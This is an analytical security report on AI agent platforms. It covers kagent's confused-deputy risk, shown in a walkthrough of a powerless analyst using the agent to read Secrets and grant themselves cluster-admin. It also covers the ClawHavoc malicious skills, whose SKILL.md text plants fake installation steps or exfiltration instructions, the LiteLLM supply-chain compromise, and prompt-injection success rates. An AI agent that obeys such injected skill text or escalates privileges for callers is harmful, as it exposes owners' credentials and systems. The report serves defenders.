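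Mage's developers turned authentication on by default in version 0.9.78, released on September 18, 2025, 16 months after the first report. The security company Aikido (2025) lists that version as the fix for CVE-2025-2129. Mage AI's *OSS changelog* (2025) presents the change as a safer baseline, "without burying the release in security-only language". An owner who skimmed the changelog could easily have missed that the update closed off a shell that had required no login.

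The new default leaves other weaknesses in place. Mage AI's *Helm* guide still lists a load balancer as the default service type, the same type that Microsoft found facing the internet. Mage AI's *Require user authentication* publishes the sign-in details for an owner account that the program creates when it first starts. Unless the owner changes those details, anyone who can reach the login page can look them up and sign in. The changelog mentions no reduction in the service account's rights, so an intruder who gets past the login may still gain control of the whole cluster. Owners should replace the default sign-in details, make the service internal unless outsiders need it, and check which roles the service account holds.

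### kagent: an agent that operates the cluster

kagent's standard installation includes k8s-agent, which helps people run their cluster by chat. kagent's *Tools Ecosystem* lists what the Kubernetes tools can do: read logs and settings, run commands inside pods, delete resources, and apply manifests, which are files that describe what the cluster should run. The agent sends its tool calls to a separate tool server, which contacts the Kubernetes API. In February 2026 Mori (2026), in *feat(helm): configurable RBAC with read-only ClusterRole support*, added ways to restrict the tool server's rights, but kept cluster-admin as the default so that existing installations would continue to work.

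By default, kagent has no login. It takes the user's identity from a header that the caller supplies, according to *OIDC proxy auth* (lets-call-n-walk, 2026), a proposal for an optional login. A caller can put any name in that header, so the name attached to a conversation doesn't reliably identify the user.

Unlike Mage AI, kagent isn't open to the internet by default, because its chart gives its services addresses that work only inside the cluster. An intruder who has broken into another pod in the cluster may still be able to reach the agent. On OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, however, the chart creates a route to the web interface from outside the cluster. Whether strangers can use that route depends on the company's network.

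Owners may also open the interface deliberately for colleagues to use. Microsoft showed that a visitor to an exposed installation could obtain the owner's Azure OpenAI keys by asking the agent. kagent keeps such keys in Kubernetes Secrets, objects for sensitive values. The Secrets stored them in Base64, which anyone can decode. A visitor could also have the agent start a pod with high privileges and use that pod to move from the cluster into the company's cloud account. Microsoft reports no actual attacks on kagent.

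### One request under two identities

Like the browsing agent in the AutoJack attack, k8s-agent can become a confused deputy, because it has broad permissions and acts for callers with fewer permissions without checking what they are allowed to do. In AutoJack, a malicious page had to trick the browsing agent, but a caller may not need to trick k8s-agent, because it is designed to operate the cluster on request.

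Suppose an analyst can open kagent in a browser but has no permissions in the cluster. The analyst asks the agent for the database password that the payroll program uses. With kagent's defaults, the request goes like this:

1. The model chooses a tool that reads resources and names the Secret that holds the password.
2. The tool server sends the request to the API server with its own token.
3. The API server finds that the token belongs to an account with cluster-admin, and returns the Secret.
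4. The agent shows the analyst the password.

Now suppose the tool server sends the request with the analyst's credentials:

1. The model chooses the same tool and names the same Secret.
2. The tool server passes the request on under the analyst's identity.
3. The API server finds no role that lets the analyst read the Secret, and refuses.
4. The agent tells the analyst that the request failed.

The model behaves the same way in both cases until the API server makes its decision. A cautious model might refuse the first request, but caution makes no difference in the second case.

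Let T be the set of actions that the agent's tools can carry out, S the set that the tool server's account may perform, and C the set that the caller may perform. With the defaults, a request r can succeed if

r ∈ T ∩ S

With the caller's identity, the condition becomes

r ∈ T ∩ C

An account with cluster-admin may do anything, so T ∩ S is T, and the agent's list of tools is the only fixed limit on what the analyst can do. The analyst's own set C is empty, so every request fails under the second rule.

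The analyst could also make this access permanent by asking the agent to create a role binding that gives the analyst's own account cluster-admin. Kubernetes normally lets an account grant only permissions it already holds, much like OpenClaw's rule for approving devices. But the API server checks the permissions of the tool server, not the analyst, and the tool server holds every permission, so the binding is allowed. The analyst would then no longer need the agent, and removing kagent would not remove the binding.

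### The same problem in other AI software

Microsoft found a similar arrangement in remote MCP servers, many of which carried out each action with the server's own rights, regardless of who requested it. The protocol supports authorization but does not require it, and some companies had put such servers online without a login, so strangers could reach ticketing systems, personnel systems and private source code. Microsoft estimates that 15 percent of remote MCP servers are "severely insecure" in this way.

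Microsoft's report also covers the company's own AutoGen Studio, which ships with authentication turned off. It isn't public by default, but copies that their owners had made public showed the API keys of connected AI services in plain text.

According to the same report, misconfigurations account for more than half of the cases in which attackers exploited cloud-native workloads (programs built to run on systems such as Kubernetes). The figure covers all such workloads, so it does not show that AI software is worse than other software. Both percentages come from Defender for Cloud, a security service that Microsoft sells, which gives the company a commercial interest in the problem. The service's customers may not be typical, and the report gives no totals. Still, the 15 percent figure is direct evidence that missing logins on MCP servers are common.

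### What each remedy costs

Version 0.9 of kagent added an optional login for its chat through a company's existing identity provider. Owners have to set up a login proxy to use it, and the default mode is still "unsecure". Version 0.9.1 came out in May, the month of Microsoft's report (kagent, 2026). A login keeps strangers out but would not stop the analyst, who works for the company. kagent's *Release Notes* state that "access control is not yet implemented" in version 0.9, so kagent could identify its users but not give them different rights.

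Separate accounts also make it harder to work together. In the discussion of lets-call-n-walk's proposal, the user dobesv complained that team members could not see each other's conversations. Version 0.10 added links for sharing them. The recipient of an interactive link can send messages and approve tool calls as if they were the conversation's owner. This helps when a colleague takes over a problem, but it may also let them do things their own account doesn't allow. Links are read-only by default, which is safer.

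**Network policy.** Kubernetes can restrict which pods may connect to each other. When an owner turns on kagent's login, its chart adds rules that let only the login proxy connect to the interface and the controller, kagent's central server. The login depends on these rules because, according to lets-call-n-walk, the controller reads a user's token without verifying it again, since the proxy has already done so. An intruder who could reach the controller directly might get in with a forged token. The rules also stop scripts and other agents from calling kagent directly unless the owner makes an exception. They don't restrict users who connect through the proxy.

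**Narrow roles.** Mori's change lets an owner limit the tool server to reading common resources, with no access to Secrets. The agent can still explain why a program keeps crashing, but a person has to fix it. The agent also can't inspect add-ons such as Istio, which manages network traffic, until the owner adds rules for them. Edka's *Agent Kubernetes Access and Network Policy* describes a stricter default on another platform, where an agent has no rights in the cluster until the owner grants some.

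Owners can also confine kagent to chosen namespaces. This setting in kagent's chart narrows kagent's own roles and the namespaces its controller watches. The tool server has a separate chart with its own role settings, which owners can easily overlook. Unless they change those too, the tool server may keep cluster-admin.

A read-only role can also allow more than reading. RBAC Atlas, a catalogue of the permissions that Kubernetes software requests, flags a role for Elastic's monitoring agent that appears to grant only read access. One of the role's permissions can let the holder run commands through a flaw in how Kubernetes handles certain connections. Logs can also contain passwords, so the analyst might still learn one through a read-only agent.

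A company can grant an agent access for each task instead of giving it one fixed role. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* that Microsoft announced such controls in October, and that they also tighten an agent's access as its assessed risk rises. An agent may then lose access partway through legitimate work.

Passing the user's identity through to the tool is the most direct way to address the confused deputy problem, and Microsoft recommends that software act for an authenticated user or agent rather than under a broad service identity. This makes the agent less useful to people with few rights, who may need its help most. A nightly job has no user present, so it needs its own identity.

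The caller's identity can also easily be lost, because every program between the chat and the API has to pass it on. Version 0.10 of kagent fixed an error that made one of its agent runtimes lose it and fall back to an unauthenticated default. The same version can limit a forwarded token to one service, so that a tool that receives the token cannot use it elsewhere.

Teleport, which sells access-control software, argues in *Kubernetes for Agentic AI* against letting agents act under a user's identity, because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the user's. This is a fair objection to handing an agent the user's token. A system can avoid the problem by giving the agent its own identity and recording both identities with each request, while still checking the user's permissions.

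Limiting the agent to the caller's rights offers little protection when the caller is an administrator. If an administrator asks the agent to explain an error and the log contains a prompt injection, the agent follows the injected instructions with the administrator's rights. kagent can reduce this risk by pausing for approval before it uses chosen tools, though this causes more interruptions. But it asks the person in the chat for approval, so the analyst could approve their own request for a role binding.

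For most owners, the read-only role is the best first step. It limits the damage that strangers, employees and prompt injection can do, even if the model or the user makes the wrong decision.

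## Third-party code: ClawHub skills and the compromised LiteLLM packages

Logins and narrow permissions do little to keep out harmful code that owners install themselves. In early 2026, attackers got such code onto owners' machines by publishing hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and by releasing two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a model gateway that many developers already trusted.

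### How a skill reaches the model

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds the skill's name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder may also contain scripts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to attack an agent through a skill. An attacker can add a harmful script for the agent to run, or put harmful directions in the text, which requires no code. In the study's example, a skill for summarising spreadsheets ends with a step that uploads the spreadsheet to an outside address, supposedly to validate it.

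When a session starts, OpenClaw reads SKILL.md from disk and places its text in the model's context before the conversation. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not check a signature, compare the files with a list of known hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents), or filter the text. OpenClaw marks the text of a web page as outside content, but it did not mark a skill's text, so the model had no reliable way to tell a stranger's instructions from the owner's.

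### The yahoofinance skill

Suwansathit and colleagues, who work at Texas A&M University, analysed a ClawHub skill called yahoofinance. It claimed to retrieve financial data but had no working finance features. The attack went like this:

1. The owner installs the skill, and OpenClaw loads its text into the model's context.
2. The text says that the finance features need a separate program, and gives installation steps for Windows and macOS.
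3. The agent passes these steps on to the owner as ordinary setup instructions.
4. The owner downloads and runs the program on Windows, or copies a command from a web page into the terminal on a Mac.
5. The attacker's code runs with the rights of the owner's account.

OpenClaw's command policy checks commands that the agent asks to run. Here the owner ran the command, so the policy did not apply, and sandboxing the agent's tools would not have helped. With OpenClaw's default settings, the agent could probably have run the command itself, so having the owner run it mattered most on machines where the owner had set stricter rules.

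The skill was also hard for a scanner to recognise because the harmful program was not in its folder. The Windows version was in an encrypted archive on another site, and the Mac command was encoded. Suwansathit and colleagues interpret the phrase "extract using: openclaw" as an instruction to run a program of that name, but "openclaw" was more likely the archive's password. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, found nearly the same wording in other skills, where "openclaw" was clearly a password that kept antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents.

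### ClawHavoc

Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. Most of these skills used a fake prerequisite, as yahoofinance did. The yahoofinance command for Macs also downloaded its program from the same internet address as the ClawHavoc skills, so yahoofinance was very likely part of the campaign.

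The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with money or valuable accounts. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube and 34 for the betting site Polymarket. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. On Macs, the skills installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and the keys used to log in to other computers.

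Two of the six malicious skills outside the campaign searched Polymarket as advertised but also contained a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine. A third, disguised as a weather tool, read the agent's settings file and sent its contents to an outside address.

VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. It reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by February 5, including 677 from one account. Koi's total on February 16 was lower, at 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700. VPNCentral's count may include copies or skills that ClawHub had already removed.

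Duplicates inflate these counts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found that 607 of them used a fake prerequisite. Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates from that collection, leaving 193 skills, and judged 148 of them clearly malicious. ClawHavoc was thus a small number of attacks published many times. The copies still increased the danger because each gave an attack another chance of appearing in search results.

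### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

News reports and surveys often confuse malicious skills, whose authors meant to harm the user, with vulnerable skills, whose authors may have made an honest mistake that someone else could exploit. This is especially common when they cite the finding that about 26 percent of some 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability.

That figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them. None came from ClawHub, although Wang and colleagues repeat the figure in their discussion of OpenClaw's skills. The study counted deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that might enable harm as vulnerabilities. A skill could count as vulnerable if it asked for more permissions than it needed or installed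 another package without specifying an exact version.

The automated scanner behind the 26 percent made mistakes in both directions. On a set of skills that people had labelled, 86.7 percent of its detections were correct, and it found 82.5 percent of the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

The false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so the estimate is reasonable under the study's own broad definition.

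Liu and colleagues found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2 percent of skills, but the real share of malicious skills is probably far lower. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment to see what they did. It confirmed only 157 malicious skills out of 98,380, or 0.16 percent. On skills.rest, one of the marketplaces in the earlier study, it confirmed 21 out of 25,187. Yang and colleagues later rechecked the 157 and classified only 95 as clearly malicious.

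Two more studies found much lower rates than Koi. *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 OpenClaw skills and classified 49 as likely malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven marketplaces, and people reviewed the 620 skills it flagged.

| Study | Skills examined | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 data | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 8,126 with at least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
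| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16, 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious | Under 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 for OpenClaw | 49 likely malicious | 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User*, February 2026 | 98,380 in public marketplaces | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, March 2026 | 150,108 in seven marketplaces | 400 confirmed malicious | 0.27% |

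Koi's percentages come from one marketplace during an attack, while the larger studies cover marketplaces that ClawHavoc had not flooded in the same way. Koi's percentages were the relevant ones for someone choosing a skill on ClawHub in early February, but they are poor estimates for skills in general.

### ClawHub's response

In February, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would scan every skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub first looks up the skill's hash in VirusTotal's database. If it finds no match, it uploads the skill for an AI tool to analyze. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily in case a harmless one has changed.

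Malware scanning could not recognise every harmful instruction written in plain English, so ClawHub added an AI reviewer called ClawScan. In June, ClawHub also adopted SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its actual behaviour. ClawScan weighs the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of fixed rules, then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Each skill now has a card listing its publisher, origin, abilities and scan results.

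OpenClaw published scan results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan rated 25,504 of them (38 percent) suspicious and 206 (0.3 percent) malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, but SkillSpector flagged only 14. SkillSpector also flagged almost half of all the skills, which suggests that it mostly detects risky abilities and is of little use for finding malware. *ClawHub Security Signals*, the accompanying paper by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, does not present the data as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

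The warnings also affected honest authors. OpenClaw says the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in about a month in spring 2026. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked suspicious. These numbers don't give an error rate, because they include only authors who appealed. Tens of thousands of skills had been marked suspicious by June, so many more wrong warnings probably went unchallenged.

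### What the scanners miss

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two of them, published on May 17, used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install password-stealing software on Macs. ClawHub's automatic check had passed one of them. A third skill hid its command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

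The remaining two skills used no malware. One gave financial advice but sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission. It downloaded the list of links each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations without updating the skill. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme to drive up the price of a token. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

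Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on skills already known to be malicious or harmless. The best scanner used by marketplaces missed 4.9 percent of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8 percent of the harmless ones. Because malicious skills are rare, most of its warnings in a real marketplace would be false. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 300 are malicious, roughly the share that ClawScan found. The scanner would catch 285 of them, but it would also flag about 17,750 harmless skills. Only about one warning in 63 would concern a malicious skill, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

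Most false alarms came from scanners flagging sensitive actions, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed them for its stated purpose. In some of the missed cases, the scanner had detected the harmful behaviour but rated its severity too low or dismissed it on review. Results also depended heavily on the language model a scanner used. On one set of real skills, Tencent's scanner had an F1 score of 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

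*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports worse results for the scanners on ClawHub. Of the cases that human reviewers thought deserved a warning, the best scanner found 61 percent and the worst 22 percent. Part of the difference arises because Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged anything that merited a closer look, while Yang and colleagues counted only clearly malicious skills. Xiong and Zhang's rates apply to a pool of just 276 skills, so they are only a rough guide to the whole marketplace.

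Users provided little extra scrutiny. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 percent of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. They also found that the number of listings had grown from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days, a net gain of about 350 a day. Checking just the new listings by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 58 hours of work every day.

### How attackers got into LiteLLM's releases

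On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the Python package index. The attackers who published malicious ClawHub skills had to persuade people to try something new, but developers and automated systems were already installing LiteLLM millions of times a week.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their code before each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe their build system installed Trivy without specifying a version and so picked up a compromised copy. They also believe the compromised scanner could read the long-lived passwords and tokens for publishing releases, because all the build steps shared the environment that held them.

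The attackers then uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process and leaving LiteLLM's public source code unchanged. LiteLLM's first notice suggested that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) agrees with the later explanation, which traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a software monitoring company, links the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already moved from Trivy to several other projects.

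### How long the versions were available, and what they stole

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first compromised version appeared at 10:39 UTC, and the packages were available for about 40 minutes. If PyPI's records are correct, they were available for longer, because PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload and blocked the packages after 2 hours and 32 minutes. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* puts the block at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check their systems, which is the safest rule to follow.

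The malicious code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.7, the code was in the part of LiteLLM that runs the gateway. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* explains that version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine could trigger the theft, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

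A mistake by the attackers helped expose the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that the malware kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch.

InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads of the compromised packages, but PyPI later counted over 119,000 in 152 minutes. That is about 780 a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 a minute for LiteLLM as a whole. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 percent of installations simply took the latest version. The number of victims is unknown, because automated systems often download the same package many times. No one has published a count of the credentials the attackers obtained.

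Owners who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image pinned its packages to specific versions. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were exposed because an agent framework or another tool had installed it. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on March 30. Affected owners also had to replace every credential on the machine.

### Why a model gateway is a valuable target

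A gateway holds keys for all the model providers a company uses, so one break-in can expose several paid accounts. Prompts and answers also pass through the gateway and may contain customer records, source code or internal documents.

LiteLLM was also useful to the attackers because developers install it on their own computers and in build systems, where it runs alongside keys unrelated to AI. PyPI warns that attackers who steal a developer's publishing tokens can use them to compromise that developer's packages, then steal more tokens from people who install those packages. LiteLLM was one step in such a chain of attacks, which reached telnyx, a telephone-services package, three days later.

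### Which defences would have stopped which attack

| Defence | yahoofinance skill | LiteLLM packages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (pinned) versions | No | Yes, for anyone already using a clean version |
| Signatures | No | Yes, if the signing key was out of reach and users checked |
| Automatic scanning | Uncertain | Too late for the first victims |
| Human review before installation | Yes | Only by inspecting the published package |
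| Running add-ons without credentials | No | Partly |

Pinning a version means installing the same release each time until the owner chooses to change it. This protected LiteLLM's Docker users, but not owners of yahoofinance, which already contained the harmful instructions when they first installed it. Pinning helps against skills that turn malicious later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Pinning would not have stopped the skill that downloaded its list of links each time it ran, because the skill itself stayed the same.

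PyPI also recommends that developers wait a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have prevented every installation of the malicious LiteLLM versions, since PyPI removed them within hours. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI suggests exempting them, which is sensible given how soon attackers exploited some of the Langflow flaws.

A signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature from its publisher would not have made the yahoofinance skill any safer. In the LiteLLM case, a signature could have revealed that the packages had not come through the normal release process, unless the signing key was stored with the stolen tokens. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, but the attack came through PyPI, where the developers have since switched to Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones and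 lets users check how a release was made.

Attackers can also misuse other people's signatures. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes skills that contained a genuine, correctly signed program from the text editor Notepad++. The program loaded the attacker's code from the same folder when it started. One of these skills had passed three security checks and was still on the marketplace skills.sh in late November.

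Scanning might have caught the yahoofinance skill, but skills with nearly identical instructions were still passing ClawHub's checks in May. Scanning could only shorten the LiteLLM attack, and the attackers had got in through a scanner. A security tool that runs inside a build system needs the same precautions as any other third-party code.

Anyone who read yahoofinance's instructions carefully would probably have wondered why a finance skill needed an unrelated program from a stranger's page. Reading the instructions is the best defence against fake prerequisites, and a single owner can do it for a handful of skills. Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the malicious code, which was only in the published packages.

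Running add-ons without credentials would have stopped the fake weather skill, which needed to read the agent's settings file, but not yahoofinance, because the owner ran the program outside the agent's environment. A gateway needs its model providers' keys, but not a developer's SSH keys or administrator access to a cloud account. An owner who kept those elsewhere would have lost much less.

LiteLLM's developers have begun applying the same principle to their build system. They plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner would have no publishing credentials to steal.

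## Hosted services an orchestrator depends on: models, messaging platforms and account tokens

Even an owner who vets every add-on and keeps strangers out of the control panel relies on other companies to run the model, carry messages and issue tokens for connected accounts. These companies can change their terms at short notice. If the orchestrator misreads data from their services, a stranger can also gain the ability to give the agent commands.

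### What leaves the machine with each model call

Suwansathit and colleagues explain that a hosted model generally retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw resends the standing instructions, loaded skills and earlier conversation with each call.

An agent that reads a report and then fetches a supplier's web page sends the report to the model provider twice, once after reading it and again after fetching the page. A password pasted into the chat may be sent with every call for the rest of the session. A sandbox limits which files the agent can open, but the contents of any file it opens still go to the provider.

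If a call fails, OpenClaw retries and can switch to another login or model. An owner who sets up a second company's model as a fallback therefore lets that company see the same conversations.

Resending the context also costs money. Providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a login secret. In April 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). At that price, an agent that makes 80 calls with 100,000 tokens of context each sends 8 million tokens and costs $24, not counting the model's answers. Prompt caching lowers this cost by letting the provider reuse text it has already processed. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a guide to using Claude models, gives a default cache time of five minutes for owners who pay through an API key.

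### Anthropic's decision of April 2026

Many OpenClaw owners avoided these charges by logging in with a flat-rate Claude subscription, until Anthropic ended this arrangement at noon Pacific time on April 4, 2026. According to the email sent to subscribers, which firloop posted in *Tell HN*, subscriptions would no longer cover "third-party harnesses" (outside agent tools), starting with OpenClaw. Owners could still use OpenClaw with their Claude login if they turned on "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately by use. Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30 percent on prepaid usage, and refunds for people who wanted to leave.

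Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the change late on the Friday before it took effect, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Some people had known earlier. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was already offering alternatives on March 27 in *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026). That fits the account of Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who said he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week.

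Anthropic's stated reason was capacity. The email said that outside tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems, and Cherny said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools. VentureBeat adds that Anthropic designed its own tools to make heavy use of prompt caching. An outside tool that uses the cache less well costs Anthropic more for the same work.

Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product before locking out open-source software. In the discussion under firloop's post, the user goosejuice made a stronger objection, arguing that subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits and that a subscriber could use up the whole allowance with Anthropic's own scheduling features. jmalicki replied that subscriptions are priced on the assumption that most people will leave much of their allowance unused,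 but an agent running all day leaves little unused.

Both arguments have merit. An allowance that most people never use up is cheaper to provide, so the strain was probably real. But Anthropic could have lowered the limits for everyone, and instead it chose a rule that favoured its own products.

The size of the subsidy is uncertain. The Next Web estimates that an OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of model calls, but gives no source. In *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, a Forrester analyst who describes heavy daily use reports costs of $25 to $50 a day after the change. That is $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, far more than the $200 a month for Anthropic's Max subscription. The analyst's figures are a better guide to what a demanding individual would pay.

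### The position since then

Anthropic has revised its terms several times. In May it announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). VentureBeat put the credit at $20 to $200, depending on the plan. Anthropic paused this change on June 15, the day it was due to begin.

Whether a subscription covers an outside tool now depends on how the tool reaches the model. OpenClaw can run a copy of Claude Code that the owner has already logged in to on the same machine, using the command `claude -p`, which runs unattended. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms, in an update of October 7, that this command still draws on the subscription's normal limits. Tools that log in to a Claude account directly may be treated differently. In July, the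 personal blog Invidious Musings reported in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) that a coding agent called Pi displayed a warning that its use would be billed as extra usage. This conflicts with Anthropic's June notice, which listed third-party apps among the uses that subscriptions covered, so owners cannot assume that a direct login is included.

The route through Claude Code isn't guaranteed either. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* allows people to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own subscription, but forbids outside developers from using subscribers' logins to route requests for them. It is not obvious which rule applies when OpenClaw starts Claude Code for its owner. Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without notice. The OpenClaw project warns owners that Anthropic can change its billing without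 a new OpenClaw release, and recommends an API key for shared or always-on gateways.

Since October, some subscriptions have also included credits that work with an API key. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists credits of $100 and $200 a month for the two Max plans. At the Forrester analyst's rate of spending, $200 would last four to eight days.

An API key makes access more predictable, but anyone who steals it can spend the owner's credits. When the monthly credits run out, requests stop unless the owner has bought more or turned on automatic top-ups. Leaving automatic top-ups off limits the bill from a stolen key, but the agent may stop working partway through the month.

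Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, days after its release. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reports that people outside the United States lost access until about the start of July. On July 8 Anthropic removed the model from regular subscriptions and offered it only on a pay-per-use basis. An API key would have avoided the interruption on July 8 but not the one caused by the export restriction.

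### Running the model locally

Running a model on the owner's hardware keeps prompts away from a provider, and nobody can withdraw the model or change its price once the owner has downloaded it. Hugging Face recommends this to people who want privacy and full control, and recommends hosted open models to those who want a capable agent quickly. Hosted open models avoid Anthropic's terms, but the prompts still go to another company.

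The main drawback of a local model is that memory limits its size, and therefore its capability. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. At 4 bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes, which a well-equipped home computer can hold. A trillion take up 500 gigabytes, and long conversations need additional memory. Most owners therefore have to choose a much smaller model than the best hosted ones. Smaller models usually make more mistakes in long tasks with many tool calls, the kind of work people give to agents.

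A smaller model may also be easier to manipulate through prompt injection, although this depends partly on how much its developer trained it to resist such attacks. An owner would need to test a local model before trusting it with mail or web pages from strangers.

Strong models do not fully protect an agent from attacks. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Tan and colleagues, leading models mostly resisted injections contained in a single message, but attacks that took several steps and planted lasting instructions in the agent's local files succeeded 95.5 percent of the time. In another, Shan and colleagues tested 47 attack scenarios, and OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17 percent.

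Given these results, tool permissions matter more than the choice of model. A weak local model that can only read a folder of notes is safer than a strong hosted one that can run any command and send mail. Owners who switch to a local model without narrowing its permissions may gain privacy but increase the risk from injected instructions.

The model server also needs protection, as the attack on NemoClaw and the hundreds of Ollama servers open to strangers showed. A local model suits private files and simple tasks, and can serve as a backup when a provider cuts off access. However, an automatic switch could leave a weaker model handling untrusted messages without the owner noticing. Owners can reduce this risk by giving the backup model fewer tools.

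### Who sent the message

Even when the model runs locally, the agent relies on the messaging platform and OpenClaw's channel adapters to identify the people who write to it. Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 OpenClaw advisories, of which 119, or about a quarter, concerned the adapters.

The study names changeable sender names as the recurring cause, but its own detailed breakdown is more mixed. It covers the first 35 of these advisories, from February 2026:

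| Type of flaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| The adapter checked a name that the sender could change | 13 |
| The adapter did not properly verify that a request came from the platform | 10 |
| The adapter leaked credentials or passed on injected content | 12 |

Changeable names were the largest group, at 37 percent of the flaws. The study does not include a similar breakdown for the 84 later advisories.

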